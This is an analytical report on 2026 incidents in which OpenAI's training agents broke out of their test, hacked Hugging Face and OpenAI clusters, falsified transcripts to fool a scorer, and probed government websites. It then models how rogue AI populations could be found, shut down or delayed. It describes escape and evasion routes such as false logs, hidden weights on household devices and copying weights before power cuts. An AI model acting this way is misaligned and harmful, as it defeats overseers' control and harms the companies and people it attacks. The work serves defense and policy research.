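| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who noticed at the time |
|---|---|---|
| May 26 | Agents in training reach the internet without permission | An OpenAI team sees some of this activity around the same time |
| June 27 | Agents probe OpenAI's research network | A monitoring tool alerts staff, who let the test continue |
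| July 4–5 | Agents overload a shared software server | Staff find signs of a break-in and take the server offline |
| July 8 | Agents in the restarted test reach the internet again | Nobody, as far as OpenAI has reported |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, by July 16 at the latest |
| July 19 | Agents gain administrator access to an OpenAI cluster | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI |
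| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and starts containing them | OpenAI and Hugging Face together |
| July 23 | OpenAI reports the research models shut down | |
| July 29 | OpenAI finds and shuts down one more version | OpenAI |

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI, whose agents were carrying it out. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reports that the company detected the intruder earlier that week, at most five days after the break-in. Hugging Face could tell that AI agents were responsible but not which model they used or who was running them. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had affected its data. OpenAI learned that its own agents were responsible only because they had also attacked its systems and set off an alarm there. The next day, the two companies discovered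 that they were investigating the same stolen credentials.

OpenAI had received warnings much earlier. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI admits that one of its teams saw agents using a message board and the internet in late May, almost eight weeks before it contained them. The managers who handled the July 5 break-in did not know how significant this was. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), staff traced suspicious activity to the agents and their message board on June 27 but decided that they didn't need to stop the test. By then the monitoring tools had worked, but staff misjudged what they had found.

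Some of the agents' activity stayed hidden until long after OpenAI had shut them down. On September 25, the company disclosed that agents had used several US government websites in unexpected ways, though it found no sign that they had reached anything private. Transluce, an independent AI research lab, had found that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a Department of Education website. *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026) reports that Transluce also found activity aimed at other federal and state agencies, and could not clearly trace some of that activity to OpenAI. Investigators looking for a rogue population would also struggle to tell which traces belong to it, and they would have no developer's logs to check against.

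Even the logs may be unreliable. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts they examined, apparently to fool the automatic scorer. OpenAI maintains that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors see, though the two findings may concern different records. Outside reviewers haven't settled how well OpenAI responded. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the company asked them to look only at July 7 to 13, which ended before its first alert about the escaped agents.

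### The agents broke out but did not escape

As far as anyone has reported, no copy of OpenAI's models ran on hardware outside OpenAI's control. The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face servers and inside an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company. But OpenAI could still switch off the models generating those commands.

Sourbut makes this distinction by separating rogue activity into four kinds. An AI breaks in when it gains access to a system without permission, and breaks out when it leaves the environment meant to confine it. OpenAI's agents did both. In October, Sourbut still classed the other two kinds, full escape and insider infiltration, as hypothetical. Sourbut says break-ins by human criminals and ordinary malware already cost trillions of dollars a year but remain largely manageable because defenders keep finding and fixing the flaws. Full escape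 is different because the developer can no longer end the incident by shutting down its own machines.

The agents may have come fairly close to having what they needed to escape. Within 13 hours of first running their own commands at Hugging Face, they had administrator-level control over parts of several clusters. Because the company's main business is hosting models that anyone can download, the agents might have been able to start copies of an open-weight model there, although the servers they controlled may not have had suitable chips. They were trying to pass a test, and copying themselves would not have helped.

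The July incident is therefore useful evidence about detection but weak evidence about eradication. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and could stop them by canceling one test and locking away one family of weights. It had a full list of its machines but still needed nine days after July 20 to find the last running version. A few months earlier, METR had assessed the most capable internal models at several AI companies. It judged in its *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* that agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them very robust against people trying to shut them down. The July agents went further than that finding might have suggested, but nothing they did contradicts METR's judgment about shutdown.

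### Who has the authority to switch it off

Finding an escaped AI would not give officials the power to stop it. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a Brown University white paper, concludes that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut the AI's electricity fast enough. The paper describes cutting grid power as the last of six possible responses and explains how each could fail.

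| Response | Who would act | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect and monitor the system | Developer or the company using the model | The AI hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
| 2. Disconnect it and cancel its credentials | Developer or cloud provider | It has accounts that nobody knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies run on machines the developer does not control |
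| 4. Shut down the facility | Data center operator | The operator refuses, is unreachable or has lost control |
| 5. Force a network disconnection | Internet carriers and exchanges | Many companies must act, and one missed connection is enough |
| 6. Cut the grid connection | Utility or government | Backup power takes over, or the AI has compute abroad |

Colgan and colleagues illustrate the problem using the example of an AI that is dangerous but not catastrophic. A mid-sized company licenses a leading developer's model, trains it further for commercial cyber operations and runs it on leased machines in a data center. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including utilities and hospital systems. It creates new credentials for itself under the company's verified account and extracts payments that it presents as consulting fees. The company sees nothing wrong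 because the agent feeds it false logs. The developer can't help because its license gave it no control over the modified agent or the machines.

This agent would pass a know-your-customer check, since a real company with a verified account is paying for the hardware. Usage monitoring might also miss it, because the company runs cyber operations and would be expected to generate unusual traffic.

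The scenario is deliberately moderate because officials might ignore legal obstacles if civilization were at stake. Otherwise, they would probably follow the usual procedures. A young rogue population would most likely look like the moderate case, causing real harm without obviously threatening everyone. Legal delays would therefore be longest when the population was smallest and easiest to remove.

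The difficulty of locating the system is one of the paper's five failure modes. Running a model takes much less compute than training it, so a model could be running at sites that are smaller, more numerous and less visible than the large training sites. Backup power is another failure mode. Colgan and colleagues point to two recent events in which data centers lost their grid connection and kept running. An AI could use that time to send its weights to another site. At one gigabyte per second, sending 5 terabytes, Greenblatt's guess for a capable model's weights, would take about 83 minutes. Officials would need to cut the network before the power, so they would have to reach every company that connects the building to the internet.

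The remaining problems are legal and institutional. If companies won't act voluntarily, Colgan and colleagues expect the realistic option to be going through the courts, with cutting grid power as a weak backstop. They also exclude any AI that can set itself up elsewhere faster than people can detect it and issue an order. This is a large exclusion because fast copying is the ability that makes a rogue population hard to control, so their pessimistic conclusion applies to a comparatively easy case.

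### What a provider can do without a court

Enforcing a cloud provider's contract may be a faster way to stop a rogue copy. These contracts commonly let the provider suspend a customer who endangers other people's systems, uses the service for crime or stops paying. If the provider knew which account a copy was using, it could probably close that account the same day without a court order.

The provider also has to be willing to close the account. It would act quickly against an account that was attacking its other customers or had run up an unpaid bill. A copy that paid on time and did ordinary freelance work would give it much less reason to act, and the evidence that no human was in charge might be weak. If the provider closed the wrong account, it could cut off a legitimate business and face a lawsuit. In the white paper's scenario, the customer is a real company with clean logs, and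 it would presumably insist that nothing was wrong.

The type of hosting matters too. A cloud provider can usually stop a single virtual machine. The operator of a building where customers install their own servers may control only the power, doors and network cables, so it would have to disconnect everything a customer had there.

Better contracts could remove some of these obstacles. Developers could license their weights only to companies that accept a remote shutdown, and providers could reserve the right to suspend an account after a credible report of a rogue AI. These terms would not bind anyone who runs an open-weight model on hardware they own.

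Current proposals mostly concern companies that already control the AI. Congressman Ted Lieu has backed a "kill switch" that, according to DW, would have a compromised AI company disable or throttle its own technical processes to stop a rogue agent. Colgan and colleagues complain that such proposals address who should decide to stop a system but neglect how to carry out the decision. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) notes that powerful AI systems run across many computers and so cannot be shut down at a single point.

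### How fast and how complete removal has to be

Suppose defenders can switch off every copy they find. The population then shrinks only if they find the average copy before it has started one new copy. A population that would double every 5 days without removal grows by about 14 percent a day, so the average copy starts a new one about every 7 days. If access controls stretch the doubling time to 20 days, defenders have about 29 days to find the average copy. The same logic underlies Moore and colleagues' 20-minute limit for quarantining Code Red, a computer worm that spread much faster.

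The July dates give a rough idea of how quickly companies can respond. OpenAI began containing its agents 12 days after they got back onto the internet. If defenders took 12 days to remove each copy, each copy in the faster population would leave about 1.7 new ones and the population would grow, while each copy in the slower population would leave only 0.4 and the population would die out. Hugging Face's five days would be quick enough to shrink either population. But the companies were noticing one very noisy attack on their own systems, and finding a quiet copy in a stranger's account could take far longer.

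The copies that defenders miss also matter. In the next table, defenders remove most copies after 5 days. The copies they miss run for 100 days before a crash, an unpaid bill or a repair ends them.

| Doubling time without removal | Longest average life at which the population still shrinks | Share of copies defenders can afford to miss |
|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 7 days | 2 percent |
| 10 days | 14 days | 10 percent |
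| 20 days | 29 days | 25 percent |

Slower growth therefore allows a mediocre search to succeed. Defenders who find four out of five copies can defeat the population that doubles every 20 days, but not the one that doubles every 5. This is probably the best argument for imperfect access controls, since defenders are unlikely to find 98 percent of anything that is trying to hide. The advantage disappears if the missed copies can run indefinitely.

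### What happened after earlier clean-ups

Defenders have a poor record of finding the last copies of worms and botnets. Conficker infections lasted for years after the 2009 takedown, although Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw before the worm appeared. Owners often had no reason to act because their infected computers still worked. Owners of hijacked TV boxes would probably be just as slow, but someone renting an expensive AI chip has more reason to check why it is busy.

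Police had more success with Emotet, a botnet that criminals used to deliver other malware. In January 2021, authorities in eight countries took over its servers and began using them to send infected computers a program that would remove Emotet on April 25. This is about as close as anyone has come to mass eradication, and it was possible because the infected computers were controlled through central servers that police could seize. By November, criminals had used another botnet to reinstall Emotet, and it was spreading again.

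Copies of a rogue AI that hold their own weights wouldn't need a center like Emotet's, but they might create one anyway. In the July attack, one agent handed out around a tenth of all assignments on the message board while it was active. Wijk and colleagues traced the assignments of 30 randomly chosen agents and found that nine had received work that originated with it. Activity against Hugging Face fell sharply on July 12, after the runs of its main coordinators had ended, though the agents had also failed to find anything useful about the scoring. If rogue copies organize themselves the same way, defenders could weaken the group by finding a few well-connected members, even if many others survived.

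The events at OpenAI also show that a population can return after a clean-up. After the July 5 break-in, staff removed exposed credentials, blocked the known flaw and rebuilt the server, which wiped the message board. They restarted the test on July 7. A day later, the agents had found another way onto the internet and built a new message board. Some ran on a model that had trained while the old board existed, so the clean-up hadn't removed what the model had learned.

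Then, on July 19, agents running on a different OpenAI model found a stolen key and some code that earlier agents had left in storage, and used them to make themselves administrators again. The earlier agents did not have to be running for this to work. To eradicate a rogue population, defenders would have to find its leftover keys, notes and stored weights as well as its running copies.

Hugging Face's response was closer to what eradication would need. It fixed the flaws that had let the agents in, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the credentials the agents had taken. In terms of the growth equation, it made new infections harder as well as removing the existing ones. But it could do this because it owned the machines, and removing a population spread across machines with thousands of owners would require each owner to do the same.

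### Measures that would reach every copy at once

If rogue copies were running all over the world, removing them owner by owner might be hopeless. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a preliminary study for the research organization RAND, Vermeer (2025) considers three drastic alternatives: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a global internet shutdown and specialized AI tools for fighting the rogue system. Vermeer chose measures that one actor could, in principle, carry out quickly and alone, without the delay of persuading every government to cooperate.

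A nuclear explosion high above the Earth creates an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics and power grids over a very wide area. To reach a rogue population spread worldwide, a government would have to set off explosions over many countries, including some that might respond with nuclear weapons. Hospitals and water systems would fail along with data centers. Even then, some copies of the AI could remain, because weights on an unplugged drive in a shielded building could survive. Such an attack would be hard to justify unless a takeover were already close.

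Shutting down the internet would do less physical damage but would not by itself stop any running copy. It would mainly stop copies from spreading and earning money, so defenders could remove copies without new ones replacing them. Suppose there are 10,000 copies, and removal alone would halve their number every 10 days. After 30 days without the internet, 1,250 are left. If the population doubles every 10 days once the connection returns, as the fast population did in the earlier example, it is back to 10,000 after another 30 days, so the shutdown has delayed its growth by 60 days.

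The internet would have to stay off for more than four months to reduce the population from 10,000 copies to one. Payments, deliveries and much of medicine depend on the internet, and so do the people trying to remove the copies. A shutdown would make more sense if defenders had a specific repair to install while the copies couldn't spread, but they would need a way to distribute it without the internet.

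AI tools that hunt for rogue copies would be the least destructive of the three measures if they worked. They would raise the removal rate and could keep working as long as the population survived. But most copies would be on other people's machines, so the tools would need permission from millions of owners or have to break in. In 2003, somebody released a simple version called Welchia, a worm that removed another worm called Blaster and installed Microsoft's fix. Welchia spread so aggressively that it clogged networks. A more capable tool could cause worse accidents, and a rogue AI might take control of it.

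### Defenders have AI too

Defenders can use AI of their own, and Hugging Face's experience in July is encouraging. An AI system that sorts security alerts flagged the intrusion. AI agents then worked through a log of more than 17,000 actions in hours, a task the company would normally have expected to take days.

People would have struggled to keep up with the attack unaided. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* lists 7,677 actions on Saturday, July 11 alone. Most of the agents' actions failed, according to Fortune (2026), but an AI attacker loses little by failing, and defenders still have to read through the failed attempts to find the actions that worked.

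When Hugging Face sent the attack logs to leading commercial models, safety filters unexpectedly blocked the requests because the filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that later spread across all eight machines in most of Zhou and Freeman's trials. Withholding such models from the public might therefore hurt defenders as well as rogue AI. Developers could avoid the filter problem by approving trusted security teams before an emergency. Hugging Face also advises other companies to have a model of their own ready.

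People at OpenAI received an alert on June 27 and decided to carry on, so better AI detection would not have solved the main problem. OpenAI now wants to automate some of those decisions. Its rebuilt response system includes an AI monitor that reads agents' written reasoning, and Axios reports that the company is aiming for "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues." An automatic shutdown is fast, but false alarms would interrupt legitimate work, and staff might respond by making the system less sensitive. It also works only on machines that OpenAI controls, and the monitor would not receive the reasoning of a rogue copy running elsewhere.

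Companies have added defenses since July. Hugging Face says a serious alert now reaches a staff member within minutes on any day of the week. OpenAI found that a review system it already offers to customers would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each July run it tested. That result is promising, but OpenAI ran the test on an attack it had already studied closely, and the next attack may look different.

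It is much less clear whether defenders have become faster at finding agents they aren't expecting. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* reports on two more disclosures in August. Britain's AI Security Institute revealed that models it was testing had tried to trick real people into adding malware to an open-source project, and OpenAI announced another case of its models hacking companies. The discoveries on government websites followed in September. More disclosures could mean that companies are looking harder, that agents are misbehaving more often, or both. In December, Verma's *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (2026) argued that AI companies had moved quickly to lock down their systems but that the ability to detect a loss of control had not kept pace with what AI can do.

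Two figures would be more useful here than a count of incidents, which can't show whether a rogue population can be found and removed. The first is the time between an agent's first unauthorized action and its shutdown, and the second is the share of cases that outsiders found first. In the July attack, the time was 12 days even counting only from July 8, and an outsider found it first. Companies could collect more such figures without waiting for another accident by releasing harmless test agents into their own networks and timing how long their security teams take to find them all.

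## What delay is worth if the response does not improve

Drills like these might show that security teams find rogue agents no faster than they did in July 2026. A skeptic would then see little point in using access controls to slow a rogue population's growth. The population would take longer to become dangerous, but defenders would still face it with the same tools and legal obstacles, so the same harm would happen later.

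### How much the extra months are worth

The skeptic's conclusion depends on how fast defenders are getting ready. Suppose that no adequate response exists yet, and that the people working on one are equally likely to finish it in any month that it remains unfinished. If λ (lambda) is the monthly rate, the chance that they are still unready after t months is

P(unready) = e^(−λt)

where e is about 2.718. At a rate of 10 percent a month, defenders who have 2 months face an 82 percent chance of being unready when the population becomes dangerous. With 9 months, the chance falls to 41 percent. These periods are close to those in the worked example, where access controls moved the dangerous date from day 66 to day 266. If the rate is zero, both chances are 100 percent and the skeptic is right.

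| Monthly rate at which a response becomes ready | Chance of being unready after 2 months | Chance of being unready after 9 months | Percentage points gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 3% | 94% | 76% | 18 |
| 10% | 82% | 41% | 41 |
| 30% | 55% | 7% | 48 |
| 100% | 14% | Under 0.1% | 14 |

The extra time is worth most when progress is neither very slow nor very fast. Defenders improving at 100 percent a month would probably be ready after two months anyway. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) finds a similar pattern in a different problem, which is how long to wait before launching a superintelligent AI if waiting makes the launch safer but people keep dying of diseases that the AI might cure. Very fast and very slow safety progress both favor launching early, in the slow case because "waiting yields little benefit".

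The constant rate is a simplification. Bostrom expects safety work to speed up once researchers can work with the finished system, and to slow down again after they have made the easy improvements. Defenders' progress might follow a similar pattern once they had captured some rogue copies and could study how they hide and spread. The first weeks after a discovery could bring more progress than the previous year.

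Some preparations also have a finishing date. If a provider will finish replacing a vulnerable login system in three months, extending the available time from 2 months to 9 lets it finish in time, but extending it from 4 months to 11 makes no difference to the replacement, which would have been finished anyway.

### Time that nobody knows about

Defenders can't respond to a population they haven't found. The period that matters most is therefore the response window, which depends on the doubling time D, the size at which defenders detect the population, and the size at which it becomes dangerous:

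response window = D × log₂(dangerous size / size at detection)

The logarithm is the number of doublings left after detection. If defenders detect the population at 10,000 copies and it becomes dangerous at 1,000,000, 6.6 doublings remain. Those doublings take 33 days if the population doubles every 5 days and 133 days if it doubles every 20. The access controls postpone the danger by 200 days, but only 100 of those days come after detection.

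The next table ignores removal and assumes that defenders start preparing only when they detect the population, then progress at 10 percent a month.

| Size at detection | Window at 5-day doubling | Chance of being unready | Window at 20-day doubling | Chance of being unready |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 66 days | 80% | 266 days | 42% |
| 1,000 | 50 days | 85% | 199 days | 52% |
| 10,000 | 33 days | 90% | 133 days | 65% |
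| 100,000 | 17 days | 95% | 66 days | 80% |

Early detection gains defenders more time when the population grows slowly. Finding it at 1,000 copies instead of 10,000 gives them 17 more days if it grows fast and 66 more if it grows slowly. But if they notice the slow population only at 100,000 copies, they have no more time than if they caught the fast one at the start.

Detection may depend on time instead of size. If a routine audit found the population on day 60 whatever its size, the fast population would have about 400,000 copies and be 6 days from the dangerous size. The slow one would have 800 copies and be 206 days away, so defenders could use nearly the whole delay. Slowing growth therefore helps defenders more when they audit regularly than when they rely on alarms that go off only once a population becomes conspicuous.

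Defenders can also use the time before detection to prepare for a rogue population in general. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, suggests installing circuit breakers, like the rules that halt stock trading in a crash or the systems that shut down a nuclear reactor. These would operate automatically when AI systems started interacting dangerously fast. Gruetzemacher thinks companies and governments could install them now with fairly little political difficulty.

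Gruetzemacher proposes them mainly for accidents, though. For an AI that resists control, Gruetzemacher recommends a series of increasingly severe measures, each approved by more senior officials than the last. Approval takes time, and the same wait uses up a much larger share of a short window. If officials needed 20 days, defenders would have 13 days left against the fast population and 113 against the slow one. Slower growth would then give them almost nine times as long to act, instead of four times.

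Defenders' best opportunity may come very early. Gruetzemacher describes a brief phase in which a capable AI has escaped control but still depends on a few identifiable machines, because it hasn't yet spread or arranged backups. Slower growth could prolong this phase, but that would help only defenders who were already watching.

### A response can stay the same and still work

A response that doesn't improve may already be enough to defeat a slower population. In the worked example, the removal rate that failed against the fast population was high enough to defeat the slow one. The skeptic has to assume that removal is too weak even for the slow population.

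Even weak removal adds a lot of time when growth is slow. Removing 2 percent a day extends the response window from 33 days to 39 for the fast population, and from 133 days to 314 for the slow one. At that removal rate, defenders have about nine months longer to respond to the slow population than to the fast one. This gives them good reason to want access controls even if they can't stop either population, as long as something useful can happen in the extra time.

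Postponing a disaster also has value in itself. Bostrom puts the average person's remaining life at about 40 years. If a takeover killed everyone, a 200-day delay would preserve 1.4 percent of that time for the average person. Across 8 billion people, this adds up to more than 4 billion years of life. That is an enormous benefit by public health standards, though the average person would still lose 98.6 percent of their remaining life.

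Delay helps more against smaller harms, such as fraud and break-ins, because these depend on how much work the copies do. By day 66 the fast population has done about 7.2 million copy-days of work and the slow one 26,000. People who would have lost money in those two months keep it for longer, and some may never lose it.

That advantage reverses if the slow population eventually reaches a million copies. It spends four times as long at every size, so it does about 29 million copy-days of work before getting there, four times as much as the fast population. People would suffer more fraud before the takeover, but they would have longer to notice it and react.

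### How delay can mislead or do harm

Rogue AI can improve during the extra time too. Better models could make each copy more capable, so a smaller population would be dangerous. If the dangerous size started at a million and halved every six months, the slow population would reach it about 26 days sooner, and the fast one less than 2 days sooner. The access controls would then delay that point by 175 days instead of 200.

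The effect on readiness could be larger. Suppose defenders become ready at an initial rate of 10 percent a month, but the rate halves every six months as rogue AI gets harder to fight. Their chance of still being unready after 9 months is then 57 percent, compared with 41 percent if the rate stayed constant. Even with unlimited time, the chance stays above 42 percent. Delay has limited value in this case, and most of it comes in the first year.

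Controls could also make the population harder to find, and a weak control that does so could be worse than none. If identity checks push copies from rented cloud servers to household devices and neglected machines, defenders may find them later. Suppose defenders would have found the population at 10,000 copies without the control, and a modest control stretches the doubling time from 5 days to 7. They would have less time to respond if they now found the population only after it passed about 37,000 copies. With a stronger control that stretches the doubling time to 20 days, they would still have more time unless they found it only after it passed 316,000.

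Perhaps the most worrying possibility is that governments and companies will treat the controls as a substitute for preparation. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan make this argument about restrictions meant to keep dangerous AI away from human attackers. They call such restrictions brittle because they rely on a single chokepoint. They say the damage would be "that much greater when the dam eventually breaks" if a technical breakthrough made capable models much cheaper to train and nobody had prepared.

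Kapoor and Narayanan also explain why governments might make this mistake. A president can restrict a few AI companies by executive order, but protecting hospitals, schools and power grids requires legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies. Restrictions are also popular because they put most of the burden on the companies that create the risk.

The readiness equation shows how much complacency would cancel the benefit of delay. If defenders have 2 months and become ready at a rate of 10 percent a month, they have an 82 percent chance of being unready when the time runs out. If access controls gave them 9 months but made them relax until the rate fell below about 2.2 percent, they would be worse off than without the controls. That would be a severe drop in effort, but budgets for dangers that haven't appeared yet are easy to cut.

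Kapoor and Narayanan don't reject every restriction. They consider chip export controls a modest measure, and they accept that testing models before release could give defenders more time. But they argue that if restrictions can provide only a few months' delay, preparing for the end of that delay should be the urgent priority.

A pause can also end too soon. According to Gruetzemacher, relaxing emergency measures before removing the AI "essentially resets the clock". An AI might plan for this by leaving its weights on household devices and restarting when it inferred from the news that the emergency was over. Officials who saw no activity during the shutdown could easily conclude that they had removed it.

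### Nominal delay and effective delay

A restriction's length can be a poor guide to how much it delays. On November 30, Anthropic announced that it had postponed pretraining, the main and most expensive stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it does what people intend) and the security of its weights. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

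The AI Futures Project estimated that the pause would delay dangerous AI capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The estimate is low because Anthropic's researchers keep working during the pause, and when pretraining starts, the company can use what they have learned.

Amodei's description and Lifland's estimate are compatible. A six-week delay can eliminate much of a company's lead over a rival while hardly affecting when dangerous capabilities arrive. Lifland's estimate also concerns progress at AI companies, not how fast a population of rogue AIs grows or how long defenders have to respond, so it doesn't mean that six weeks of access controls would give defenders only 2 or 3 days.

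Lifland expects more from waiting periods, in which a company waits a set time before using each new model for AI research. Anthropic is trying 14 days, and Amodei wants a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days.

| Measure | Effective delay, median estimate |
|---|---|
| One pretraining pause of at least six weeks | 2 to 3 days before dangerous capabilities arrive |
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks before AI fully automates AI research, and 4 weeks before it can do nearly all white-collar work |
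| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months for the same two milestones |

The estimates for waiting periods assume that companies observe them throughout the period of rapid progress and, for the longest waiting period, that companies apply it to every small improvement. Lifland also stresses that the results are very uncertain. But the comparison suggests that a recurring short obstacle can matter more than a long one that happens once.

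The same should hold for access controls. If a provider shuts out rogue copies for six weeks but they find another provider in two days, they lose about two days of growth. A check that adds one day to every doubling delays growth from 100 copies to a million by 13 days. Regulators should therefore measure how much longer a control makes it take to obtain compute by any route, not how long it keeps one route closed.

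### What to do with the time

Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the difficulty with proposals to slow AI down was always the question "What would you do with the extra time?" He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models couldn't yet deceive people or carry out cyberattacks well enough for researchers to learn much from them. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models are far more informative, so he expects an extra year or two to be much more useful now.

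Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, gives one answer in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, which is about people who use AI to hack infrastructure or make biological weapons. A new ability first appears in a few expensive models and becomes widely available later. Toner calls the time in between an "adaptation buffer", because defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can use the time to prepare.

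Toner recommends lengthening the buffer. Keeping the most advanced models private for a while would delay when everyone has the ability, and better forecasts would let defenders start sooner. During the buffer, governments could train the operators of critical infrastructure, add the best models' defensive capabilities to widely used security software, and plan how the economy would recover from a major attack.

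Toner explicitly excludes AI takeover from this argument. People have often adapted to dangerous new tools, but they have no experience with machines more capable than themselves. The exclusion matters most for a rogue AI at the frontier. A population of rogue AIs running on an open-weight model is closer to the case she has in mind, because leading models will usually have had the same skills earlier.

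Such a buffer may already have begun for replication on household devices. Zhou and Freeman forecast in October that small models would have the skills needed by the end of the year. If that forecast held outside their simplified test, defenders would have had less than three months' warning. With a 10 percent chance of becoming ready each month, they would have about a one in four chance of being ready in time.

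*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) lists preparations more systematically. It traces how an AI ability leads to damage and identifies three points at which to intervene after the ability has spread. Avoidance makes a harmful activity harder to carry out, defense keeps the activity from succeeding, and remedy limits the damage when it does succeed.

Access controls on rogue AI fit Bernardi and colleagues' definition of avoidance, which includes denying an AI system the resources it needs. Defense would include fixing the flaws that copies use to break in. The paper's examples of remedy include backup power for hospitals and drills for restarting the electricity grid. Because defense and remedy make each copy less dangerous, they would still help if defenders never got better at finding copies.

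In the equations, this raises the dangerous size. If better-protected infrastructure raised the number of copies needed for an attack from 1 million to 10 million, the response window would grow by 17 days for the fast population and by 66 days for the slow one. If the available compute could support only 2 million copies, the population would never reach 10 million. Preparation could therefore turn a delay into prevention, provided that it kept up with improvements in rogue AI.

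Bernardi and colleagues warn that society's adaptation might not keep up with AI. Adaptation requires people to identify a risk, choose a response, carry it out and check whether it worked, then start again. Society took decades to act on the known dangers of smoking, and AI changes much faster. Their example of losing control is institutions gradually handing decisions to AI, so they offer no tested plan for dealing with AI copies that spread by themselves. They recommend releasing new models in stages to give everyone else more time to adapt.

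Gruetzemacher gives another reason to prepare for the side effects of fighting rogue AI. Officials will hesitate to shut down networks or data centers that hospitals and food supplies depend on, but they are more likely to order a shutdown in time if they know that people could cope with it. Backup systems for these services could therefore shorten the response, even if they seem unrelated to AI.

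Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) take a more optimistic view of the summer's incidents in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*. They point out that the agents' misbehavior became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they did. If future incidents follow this pattern, defenders will get a series of warnings before they face a dangerous population of agents. The pattern is hard to confirm, though, because agents that hid their misbehavior well would be missing from the record.

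Kapoor and Narayanan want companies to invest in AI control, which means security measures that work even if an AI has bad goals. They recommend research into controlling more capable agents, practical tools based on existing methods, and changes within companies so that staff use those tools. They favor making companies legally liable for what their agents do. They also want defenses against specific dangers, starting with cyberattacks, because they don't accept that going rogue is enough to make an agent catastrophic.

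They think known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, and they admit they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. If they are right, part of the problem in July was a failure to use existing defenses. Extra time doesn't fix that by itself. Liability or enforceable standards might, and could speed up progress fairly soon because nobody would have to invent anything first.

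There is still no agreement on how much time would be enough. Amodei believes a year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years, and probably an agreement with China. They are discussing how to build AI safely, not how to hunt down rogue copies, but the readiness equation shows how much such a disagreement matters. At 10 percent a month, two years would leave a 9 percent chance of being unready. At 3 percent a month, the chance would be 49 percent, and reducing it to 5 percent would take more than eight years.
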